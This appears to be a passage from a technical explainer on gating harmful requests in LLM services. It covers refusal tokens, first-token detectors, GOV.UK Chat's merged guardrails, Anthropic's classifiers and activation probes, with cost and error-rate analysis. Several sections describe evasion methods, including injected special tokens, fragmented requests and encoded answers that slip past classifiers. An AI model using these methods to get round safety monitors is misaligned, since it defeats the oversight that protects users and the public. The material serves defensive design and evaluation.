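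In the last row, the classifier caught nearly everything unsafe but refused two thirds of the safe prompts, so the near-zero attack success rates that Feng and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper are much less impressive than they seem. They used a fixed cut-off for the classifier's score. A different cut-off might have given a better balance between catching unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, and a refusal token is meant to allow that adjustment.

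A user might also type the respond token into a message to make the model act as if it had already decided to answer. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tested this with a different special token, which is meant to mark hazardous knowledge and should be written only by the operator's server. Typing it didn't make the model refuse less. Qwen2.5-14B refused 86.3% of a set of hazardous biology questions without the token and 88.8% with it. When the tokenizer had no entry for the token, the typed string split into five ordinary tokens and the model refused 97.3%. A respond token is more directly linked to answering, so the bank should test its own or make sure that user text can never produce it.

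### Ordinary models already have something like a refuse token

Chat models begin most refusals in nearly the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 harmful prompts when it always chose the most likely token, and 87 of those refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that for Llama-3.1-8B, the word "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. The same pattern appears in the probabilities for the first token, before the model has written anything. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26.

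An operator can therefore read a gate score from the first step of a model without special training. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) did this in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, some months before the refusal-token paper. They noticed that even when a model answers a toxic prompt, the words that would begin a refusal have a raised probability. Their first idea was to generate 100 responses to each prompt and count the refusals, but that takes far too much computation for live use. The scores for the first token give similar information in one step.

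The MULI detector computes a weighted sum of the model's scores for every possible first token. Fitting the weights on labelled prompts is the only training, and most weights end up close to zero. The table shows the share of toxic prompts that each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts. ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are sets of real chatbot prompts. MULI used Llama 2 7B.

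| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS, 1% | LMSYS, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81% | 43% | 89% | 67% |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 5% | 68% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39% | 6% | 82% | 64% |

This is some of the better evidence that a gate can sit inside the answering call, because it compares detectors at equal false-alarm rates. But some of MULI's lead comes from Hu and colleagues fitting it on prompts from the same source as the test. When they fitted it on the other source, it caught 33% of harmful prompts on ToxicChat and 31% on LMSYS at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. That is still well ahead of Llama Guard, but on LMSYS it is only half of what OpenAI's service caught. The results at 0.1% are also imprecise, because that rate allows only about five false alarms in either test set.

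MULI depends on the model's own safety training. It worked better on models that resist attacks well and much worse on a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, where it caught 18% of toxic ToxicChat prompts at the 0.1% setting. Hu and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who know about it. Disguising a request so that the model begins with "Sure" might well lower the MULI score too, and the detector would then fail on the same requests as the model.

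### "Do Stop Me Now": predicting the reply from the first step

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, aimed to save money by using the first generation step to recognise interchangeable replies, such as a refusal or "You're welcome!", before the model wrote them in full.

Kainan and Zychlinski built a set of about 3,000 chats with four labels: refusals, ordinary requests, chats that end with the user's thanks, and bare greetings. The refusals came from the harmful prompts in AdvBench, and about 500 ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chat models. Language models extended many of these into longer conversations. For each chat, the researchers recorded the logarithms of the first token's probabilities. They gave a new chat the majority label among the three recorded chats with the most similar values.

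| Model | Chats classified correctly | F1 for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.7% | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.5% | 0.998 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 99.4% | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.9% | 0.995 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 0.987 |

The two commercial models reveal only the 20 likeliest first tokens, and that was nearly enough.

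These scores are so high partly because the task is easy. The test pairs plainly harmful AdvBench prompts with plainly harmless Alpaca prompts and has no cases like the customer with the wrong payslip. The labels also describe the prompt rather than the reply, so a chat in which the model answered a harmful prompt would still be labeled "refusal". In addition, the same harmful prompt can appear both alone and after an invented earlier exchange, so many chats are related. Unless related chats were kept together when the data was split for testing, the classifier's examples could often include a near-copy of the test chat.

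Some ordinary chats landed close to the refusals, mostly ones in which the user asked the model to translate or summarise a missing text and the model was about to explain that it couldn't. The first token apparently signals "I can't" whether the request is harmful or merely impossible. CoCoNot contains the same mixture of requests. A bank that replaced every such reply with its standard refusal would imply that some customers who had only forgotten an attachment had asked for something harmful.

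Kainan and Zychlinski also checked whether the signal covers an operator's own rules. They asked each small model for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without an instruction not to give one. With the instruction, the first-token probabilities moved towards the refusals. This is encouraging for a bank whose rules go beyond what the developer trained, but the paper shows it for only this one request.

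Reasoning models needed a workaround because their first token normally begins the reasoning, not the reply. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning section and read the next token. The high scores for those models therefore reflect their behavior without reasoning. An operator who wants the gate to benefit from reasoning has to have the model generate it before the signal is available.

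### What stopping early saves

Kainan and Zychlinski claim substantial savings but didn't measure any. Stopping early saves only the rest of the output, because the model has already processed the input.

In the earlier cost example, a refused request costs $0.0088 for 2,200 input tokens and $0.0010 for a 50-token refusal. Stopping after the first token saves $0.00098, or 10% of the request's cost. At a refusal rate of 5%, this saves about 0.25% of the total bill. The customer would also see the complete refusal about a second sooner.

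The saving is ten times larger when the first step detects a forbidden request that the model was about to answer at length, since a 500-token answer costs $0.01. In that case the early stop acts as a gate, and preventing the answer matters more than saving money. Kainan and Zychlinski also suggest having a smaller model write predictable replies, which would require it to process the input again.

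### The trained token and the prompted decision field

| | Trained refuse token | Prompted decision field |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the answer | 1 token | About 15 tokens |
| Delay at 0.02 seconds per token | 0.02 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Refusal rules in the input | None, if training covers them | About 200 tokens |
| Making the gate stricter | Change the threshold | Change the threshold if probabilities are available, otherwise the instructions |
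| Making the gate more lenient | Change the threshold | Change the instructions, or make a second call |
| Adding a new kind of refusal | New examples and another training run | A new line in the instructions |
| Access needed | Fine-tuning and control of the first token | An ordinary API |

At the prices in the cost example, the token saves $0.00028 per request in output and up to $0.0008 in input, or up to $108 per 100,000 requests. With prompt caching, the saving falls to $32. These savings have to cover the cost of collecting and labelling examples and training the model, and the operator has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a newer model. A small service would probably never recover the expense.

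The stronger reason to train a token is control over the threshold, but a threshold only changes how strictly the model applies the policy it learned. It can't change the policy. If the bank decides next week that its chatbot must stop discussing cryptocurrency, adjusting the threshold for a forged-documents token won't help, but someone can edit the instructions for a decision field in a few minutes.

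The cake experiment suggests a compromise. If first-token probabilities change with the rules in the instructions, an operator that runs its own model could write the policy as text and still set a numerical threshold on the first step. This approach would need testing on far more than one recipe, including on permitted requests that come close to breaking the rule.

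## Merging the checks with each other but not with the answer: GOV.UK Chat

The single-call designs described so far all put the refusal decision in the same output as the answer. An operator can instead generate the answer in its own call and merge only the checks with each other. The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, did this with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the site's guidance. Its engineers publish short records of their design decisions and reasoning, but these include few figures to test the reasoning against.

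### The decision of July 2024

In July 2024 the GOV.UK Chat team was preparing for a live pilot. Red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could solve by rewording the chatbot's instructions. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the team decided to check each answer after the model had written it. The team considered three ways to build these checks, which it calls guardrails.

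| Option | Advantages the team listed | Drawbacks the team listed |
|---|---|---|
| One model call per guardrail | Transparent and flexible, and each check can use a different model | Rate limits, token use, waiting time, cost |
| One call that combines all the guardrail prompts | Better on all four of those points | Less transparent, and a complex prompt might fail |
| A fine-tuned model | Accuracy and tailored responses | Extra running costs, a large training set, retraining |

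The team chose the combined prompt and ran it in a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also decided to show users one general message when an answer failed, without naming the guardrail responsible.

The team said it chose the combined prompt because its accuracy was good in testing and it used fewer tokens, less time and less of the rate limit. It compared only these savings with the alternatives, which were separate guardrail calls and some early work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5. It didn't say that the combined prompt was as accurate as separate calls, and it published no error rates for either. It also acknowledged that, without a finished fine-tuned model, it would have no evidence-based comparison with fine-tuning.

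The team made this choice partly to leave enough time for testing and revision before the pilot's deadline. It planned to assess the false positive rate later, "with particular attention", because wrongly blocked answers would make the chatbot less useful. The team wrote that misses were acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable for a small trial, but a public service can't be as tolerant of misses.

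GOV.UK Chat merges several output checks into one but still generates the answer in a separate call. Every checked answer therefore takes at least two calls, so this isn't single-call guarded generation.

### Five checks as five calls and as one

Suppose the answer is 1,000 tokens long and the service has five rules, each of which takes 200 tokens to explain. These numbers are illustrative, since the team hasn't published its own. With five separate calls, the model reads the answer five times. With one call, it reads the answer once, followed by all five rules. In general, if there are *k* rules of *q* tokens each and the answer has *L* tokens, the difference in input is

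*k*(*L* + *q*) − (*L* + *kq*) = (*k* − 1)*L*

so merging saves four readings of the answer here, and the length of the rules makes no difference. The table allows 5 output tokens for each separate verdict and 10 for the combined one, at the Opus 5.5 prices from the earlier cost example.

| | Five separate checks | One combined check |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens for checking | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens for checking | 25 | 10 |
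| Cost of checking one answer | $0.0245 | $0.0082 |
| Calls per answer, including the answer itself | 6 | 2 |
| Answers per minute if the provider allows 600 calls | 100 | 300 |

The five separate checks would cost more than writing the answer, whose output costs $0.02. The last row may have mattered just as much to the team in 2024. A month before the guardrail decision, Government Digital Service's *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) described OpenAI's cap on the number of calls the service could make each minute.

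The effect on waiting time depends on whether the application runs the separate calls one after another or in parallel. If each call takes 0.7 seconds, five in a row take 3.5 seconds. Five calls run in parallel could finish in about 0.7 seconds, no slower than the combined check, but the application has to wait for the slowest one. If one call in 20 is unusually slow, 23% of answers will have at least one slow check.

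Prompt caching narrows the cost difference but doesn't remove it. If each separate prompt begins with the answer, and the answer is just long enough to cache, the later checks can reuse the stored copy. The five checks then cost about $0.0103, but the others have to wait until the first has stored the text. The combined check can instead cache its 1,000 tokens of rules, which are the same for every answer. Padding the rules slightly to reach the minimum length for caching brings its cost down to about $0.0044 on a busy service.

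GOV.UK Chat had a related problem with its answering prompts, which combine fixed instructions with excerpts from GOV.UK pages that change from question to question. Through Amazon's general interface, the team could cache only the whole prompt, so it could reuse a cached prompt only when the same excerpts appeared in the same order. In July 2025, the team switched to Anthropic's own software library, which can cache the fixed instructions alone (Government Digital Service, *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models*, 2025).

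### What a single verdict hides

If the combined check returns only "blocked" or "allowed", staff can't tell which rule caused a false refusal. Suppose each of five rules wrongly flags 1% of good answers, independently of the others, and any one flag blocks the answer. The service then blocks 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of its good answers. Separate calls would block just as many, but staff could see from the logs which rule was at fault. The service would also block 4.9% if a single rule caused all the false refusals, and staff couldn't tell from the combined verdict that only that rule needed rewriting.

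The current version of GOV.UK Chat recovers most of this information. According to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the checking model returns `False | None` for an acceptable answer. For an answer that breaks rules 3 and 4, it returns `True | "3, 4"`, and the code translates the numbers into meaningful names. This adds a few tokens but no extra call. Users can still see one general message while staff see which rule was broken.

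Naming the rules doesn't give the team separate control over each one. The model writes "True" or "False" before any rule number, so it gives one judgment on all the rules together. If the code reads the probability of "True" as a score, the team can set only one threshold for all of them. To be strict about personal information but relaxed about tone, the team would have to say so in the prompt. A schema with a separate verdict for each of the five rules would give five scores in the same call, but the model would write the verdicts in sequence, so earlier ones could influence later ones.

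A combined prompt is also harder to edit. When each rule has its own prompt, changing one doesn't affect the other checks. In a combined prompt, a new sentence about political opinions could change how the model judges legal advice, so the team has to retest every rule after every edit. If the checking call fails, or text in the answer misleads the model, all five checks fail at once. The application can hold the answer back when the call fails, but it gets no warning when the model has been misled.

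### Whether a combined prompt judges each rule as well

Guard models normally check several categories in one classification call, and Llama Guard's output has nearly the same format as GOV.UK Chat's. But Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for this task, while the 2024 design gave a general model a longer set of instructions. In *Protect*, Avinash and colleagues instead trained a separate version of their guard for each kind of violation. We can't tell from either approach how much accuracy GPT-4o lost, if any, when the team combined its prompts.

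A combined prompt can misidentify which rules an answer breaks and still produce the right gate decision. If an answer contains both a phone number and illegal advice, the check may flag only the phone number, but the application will still block the answer. The serious error is missing the only violation in an answer, which a long list of rules makes plausible, particularly when the broken rule is hard to apply or rarely relevant.

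An average can hide such a failure. Suppose separate prompts catch 95% of violations of each of the five rules, and the combined prompt matches that on four rules but catches only 80% on the fifth. With the same number of test cases for each rule, the overall rate would fall only from 95% to 92%. The team could still consider that a good result, even though the share of violations missed under the fifth rule would have risen from 5% to 20%.

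Merging the checks might also reduce false refusals. Any one of five separate checks can wrongly reject a harmless answer, whereas a model that sees all the rules together makes one overall judgment and may be less likely to apply any single rule too broadly. A comparison of the two designs therefore needs to measure misses for each rule and false refusals for the whole set of rules.

The team has most of what it needs to run this comparison. Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* tests individual components of the chatbot by comparing their output with the expected output, but its public page contains no results. Outsiders can't easily run the comparison because the team kept the prompts private when it opened its code in January 2025. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that some of the prompts contain inflammatory examples of what the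 chatbot must not write, and that jailbreak testing had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy makes published error rates more important.

### How the service works now

GOV.UK Chat has since moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's and added checks before the answer. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), names Claude Sonnet 4 as the language model and describes classifying the question, writing the answer and checking the answer as distinct tasks.

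The gate first uses ordinary code, with no model call, to search the question for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If the code finds one, it rejects the question.

A model call then checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, meaning an effort to trick the system into giving a forbidden response, and returns pass or fail. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also describes a question router, in which the model chooses from a fixed set of response strategies depending on whether the user is, for example, greeting the chatbot, asking for personal advice or asking something that GOV.UK guidance can answer. The router keeps harmful and irrelevant questions away from the answering step and can offer the user something more helpful than a flat refusal.

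If the question gets through, the application searches GOV.UK for relevant passages and makes another call to write an answer from them. The combined guardrail call checks that answer before the user sees it. GOV.UK Chat is therefore a filter-then-generate pipeline with a merged output check. From these descriptions, a fully answered question seems to take four language-model calls: the jailbreak check, the router, the answer and the output check. With five separate output checks, it would take eight.

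The answering call could also act as a small gate by returning a field that marks the question as not answered. The Government Digital Service describes structured JSON output for this call, and "partial" answers when GOV.UK covers only some of what the user asked, but its descriptions don't list the fields or mention one for unanswered questions. Such a field would suit this service because the model often needs the retrieved passages to determine whether the guidance answers a question. The service would then use single-call guarded generation for questions of scope, alongside separate checks for safety.

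### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service has run two public pilots, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app. Participants asked about 26,000 questions, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts, all of which the guardrails prevented. This is encouraging but hard to interpret as an attack success rate, because the post doesn't explain how the team identified the attempts, and the count would miss any successful attack that nobody noticed. Even if the 508 were a complete and random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

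The count also combines different systems. About nine in ten questions came from the web pilot, and the service has changed models over time. It also doesn't separate attempts stopped by the jailbreak check from those stopped by the router, the output check or the answering model's own refusal, so we can't use it to judge how well the combined output check works.

Before the first pilot, the team wrote in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it had strengthened the guardrails after earlier tests but that jailbreaking was still possible. The 2025 transparency record reports that later tests, including work with the UK's AI Security Institute, found the chatbot resilient overall, but that nobody could guarantee that every attack would fail.

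The pilots did not produce a published false refusal rate, the figure the 2024 decision singled out. Only about one question in 52 was a jailbreak attempt, so false refusals matter a great deal. If the checks wrongly blocked 1% of the remaining questions, they would refuse about 260 questions for no good reason, roughly half the number of attacks. The service now answers 88% of questions within its scope. The other 12% presumably includes wrongly blocked answers, but also questions for which the chatbot couldn't find suitable guidance.

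Waiting time is a more visible drawback. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones. Showing the text as the model writes it also tested well, but the team says it would have to redesign some of its guardrails first.

Checking each answer in pieces would make the merged prompt even more useful. If the application divided the 1,000-token answer into ten pieces and checked each one separately, the merged prompt would need ten calls and separate prompts would need fifty. The ten calls would still use 11,000 input tokens, because the model would process the 1,000 tokens of rules each time. Caching the rules would avoid most of that processing. A rule that depends on the whole answer, such as one against giving misleading advice, would be difficult to apply to a single piece.

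In *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, Hargrove (2026) announced the official launch of GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March. She reported that the service performed at the same level as in the recent pilot, but she gave no error rates for the guardrails.

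## Keeping the classifier separate and making it cheap: Constitutional Classifiers and activation probes

GOV.UK Chat saved calls by merging its checks with each other. Anthropic kept the gate on its Claude models separate from the answer and worked on reducing the compute the gate uses. The gate is mainly meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published compute overheads and error rates for several versions, which few operators do.

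### The 2025 system: one classifier for the request and one for the answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use an input classifier to check the request and an output classifier to check the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the application stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the text as it arrives, which GOV.UK Chat's output check doesn't allow.

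The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. Language models write training examples from the rules, and the team adds translations, paraphrases and known styles of attack. The same examples can train any kind of classifier. Changing the policy means editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

The first prototype was robust but far too strict. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. None found one. One report looked like a success at first, but a bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

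The improved version used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, whereas Sonnet's own refusals blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimated that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on the price of tokens in typical traffic and assuming efficient caching.

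23.7% of the bank's $0.018 answering call is about $0.0043, roughly three times the break-even price of a filter in the earlier cost inequality, so the merged gate would be much cheaper. However, the inequality assumes that both designs refuse the same requests, and here the model's own refusals stopped far fewer attacks than the classifiers did.

A second test showed the same pattern when Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the testers' queries against several configurations. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Neither test included a merged gate with a decision field or a prompt like SAGE, so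 they show only that trained refusals alone were a weak gate against these attacks.

### A classifier that reads the request and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two classifiers that each check only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes two kinds of attack that exploit it. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request across harmless-looking material, so the input classifier doesn't flag it. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, so the output classifier can't identify what the answer is about without the request.

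Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability even less.

Anthropic's solution was an *exchange classifier*, which judges the request first and then checks the answer alongside the request as the model writes it. A request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to assemble them. A coded answer is also easier to recognise next to the instruction that set up the code. Anthropic didn't need to train a special classifier for this, because its existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

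Testers tried to break both systems by getting answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate per query fell by more than half, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally vulnerable.

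Attacks on the exchange classifier also took longer to find. Testers found four attacks on the old system that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier increased the safeguard's compute by half, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

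### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

Anthropic then used a cascade to reduce computation. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the small one flags. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because flagged exchanges go to the larger classifier instead of being refused immediately.

The first-stage classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the second, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on every exchange, while only around 10% of traffic reached the second. Any further large saving therefore had to come from the first stage.

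The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this reduction came from newer models and better-optimised software, as the updated second-stage classifier alone would have used three times less compute than the old one. The cascade itself contributed roughly a factor of two.

A cascade can save computing power without saving time. *COGNIT-Guard* (Hao Chen, 2026) describes a cascade for Chinese legal and compliance questions, with a conventional classifier on an ordinary processor followed by a 322-million-parameter model on a dedicated AI chip. The first classifier settled 123 of 130 queries. The average wait was still 41.63 milliseconds, almost twice the 21.77 milliseconds the larger model took on its own, because the first stage was slower. An operator that cares mainly about waiting time should check that the first stage is also fast.

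A cascade can't catch requests that its first stage misses, so if that stage misses 5% of forbidden requests, the whole system misses at least 5%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks. The cascade had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 test queries, about the same rate as the exchange classifier. Expert testers outside the main programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

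### How the probe works

An activation probe reads the answering model's internal states, which are lists of numbers called *activations*. The model produces one list for every token at each layer.

Anthropic's probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each token *t*, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ contains the activations from all layers, *w* contains the weights, and *b* is a constant. A higher *z*ₜ means stronger evidence of harm, and the function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the score into a probability.

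A single word can produce a high score by accident, so the probe doesn't act on one token alone. During training, it averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4. The average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 4%, so the spike does no damage. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead:

*s*ₜ = *α* *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *s*ₜ₋₁

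where *α* sets how much the newest token counts. This is more convenient because the server has to store only one number between tokens.

Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must make a judgment at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful, since half of the examples containing it are labeled "harmful".

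Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position in an exchange in proportion to e^(*z*), where *z* is the averaged score at that position. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training on a harmful exchange therefore concentrates on the part that looks harmful and mostly ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on whatever came closest to a false alarm, which is useful because one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

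Each modification improved the probe in Anthropic's tests, and using both worked best. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, provides a partial outside check. Ant Group trained several probes on the same data and the same model, changing only the training method. Its reproduction of Anthropic's method had an average F1 of 0.865 on harmful responses, compared with 0.854 for ordinary training. It was also better at locating where the harmful part begins, with an AUROC for individual tokens of 0.948, compared with 0.923. Ant Group's own variant had a slightly higher F1, 0.873, and the same AUROC.

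### What the probe costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* works through an example with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. It takes the 27-billion-parameter version to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so the number of operations per token is

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. That is about 21,000 times as many as an activation probe needs. The ratio would still be above 10,000 if the guarded model had twice as many activations.

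By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The separate classifier would add about 15% to that, and the probe less than 0.001%. For the bank's typical request, with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer, the probe would need about 0.94 billion operations in total, less than an eighth of what the separate classifier uses on a single token.

Real servers also have to move data, so operation counts don't translate directly into money. In its developers' tests, SingProbe, a somewhat more complex probe, added less than 0.5% overhead when run inside two common serving programs. That is still a small fraction of the 2025 system's 23.7%.

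### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests to compare its probe with the two classifiers from the cascade. It set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one. When it used activations from all layers, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks.

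However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports this without giving a rate. All three classifiers had the same false refusal rate on WildChat, but few people there ask about advanced chemistry. A setting that seems acceptable for ordinary traffic could still refuse too many of a toxicologist's harmless requests.

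Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the best results, clearly beating either one alone and also beating the average of the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's scores being less correlated with the larger classifier's, on the attack exchanges, than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose each classifier's scores have a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 4 for forbidden ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the threshold allows 0.1% false refusals, one classifier misses 18% of forbidden requests. If the scores of two equally good classifiers are averaged, and the threshold is adjusted to keep false refusals at 0.1%, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 + *ρ*)/2), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors.

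| Correlation between the two classifiers' errors | Standard deviation of the average | Forbidden requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 1.00 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 6% |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 0.71 | 0.5% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that a second classifier adds little if it makes nearly the same errors as the first. If its errors are different, it can be valuable even if it is no more accurate. It makes sense that the probe's errors would differ, since it uses another model's activations, whereas Anthropic's external classifiers are similar models that process the text themselves.

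The production system combines averaging with a cascade. The probe monitors every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a chemistry student's question scores 2 on the probe and −5 on the external classifier. The probe's score alone corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, but the combined score of −1.15 corresponds to 24%. The external classifier can therefore correct some of the probe's false alarms.

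In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a safeguard scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the external classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal, so fewer than 1% of the escalated requests would have been refused.

If each escalation takes one extra call, this design averages about 1.06 calls per request, compared with 1 for the single-call design and nearly 2 for a pipeline that filters everything. In the bank's example, reading 2,000 tokens in 5.5% of exchanges at a Haiku-like price would add about $0.00011 per request, which is below every break-even price calculated earlier.

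### Four versions compared

| System | Compute for the safeguard (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of production traffic refused | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | Claude Opus 4 |
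| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The compute column gives each safeguard's compute as a percentage of the old classifier pair's, not of the answering model's. The production system's value of 3.5 therefore means that it uses 3.5% as much compute as the old pair. If the old pair added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer, as the 2025 version did, the production system would add about 0.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic rebuilt the old pair with different classifiers for the comparison and the guarded models use different amounts of compute.

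The production system refused 0.05% of live traffic, about a third less than the old pair's 0.073%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the 0.05% as a large improvement on the 0.38% from 2025, but those two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons only. The table shows the share of live traffic that each system refused, with classifiers for a wider range of weapons and different thresholds.

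The last step cut compute eightfold but increased refusals from 36 to 50 per 100,000 requests, which may be a good tradeoff. These rates include correct refusals, so they aren't false refusal rates. If 10 of the 50 refused requests were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the false refusal rate would be about 0.04%.

The vulnerability rates suggest steady progress, but the production system's rate, the last one, is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If that system were as vulnerable as the old pair, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for improvement is stronger when the three later systems are combined. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the later systems were no less vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to them would occur less than 5% of the time.

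Even that calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, but one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving testers more information about what counted as a success. The extra information should make attacks easier to find, so it probably made the test harder for the newer systems.

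The safeguards also protected different models, and a model with better safety training would refuse some of the attacks that a classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this had little effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because their earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. Sonnet 4.5 may still have contributed to the result in the last row.

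### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a different kind of misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services. These requests are hard to recognise because an attacker's question may closely resemble one from a security engineer, or even an ordinary programmer. These probes classify the request but not the answer.

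The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, with two probes. One averages its scores over the whole prompt. The other, which the researchers chose for further tests, takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
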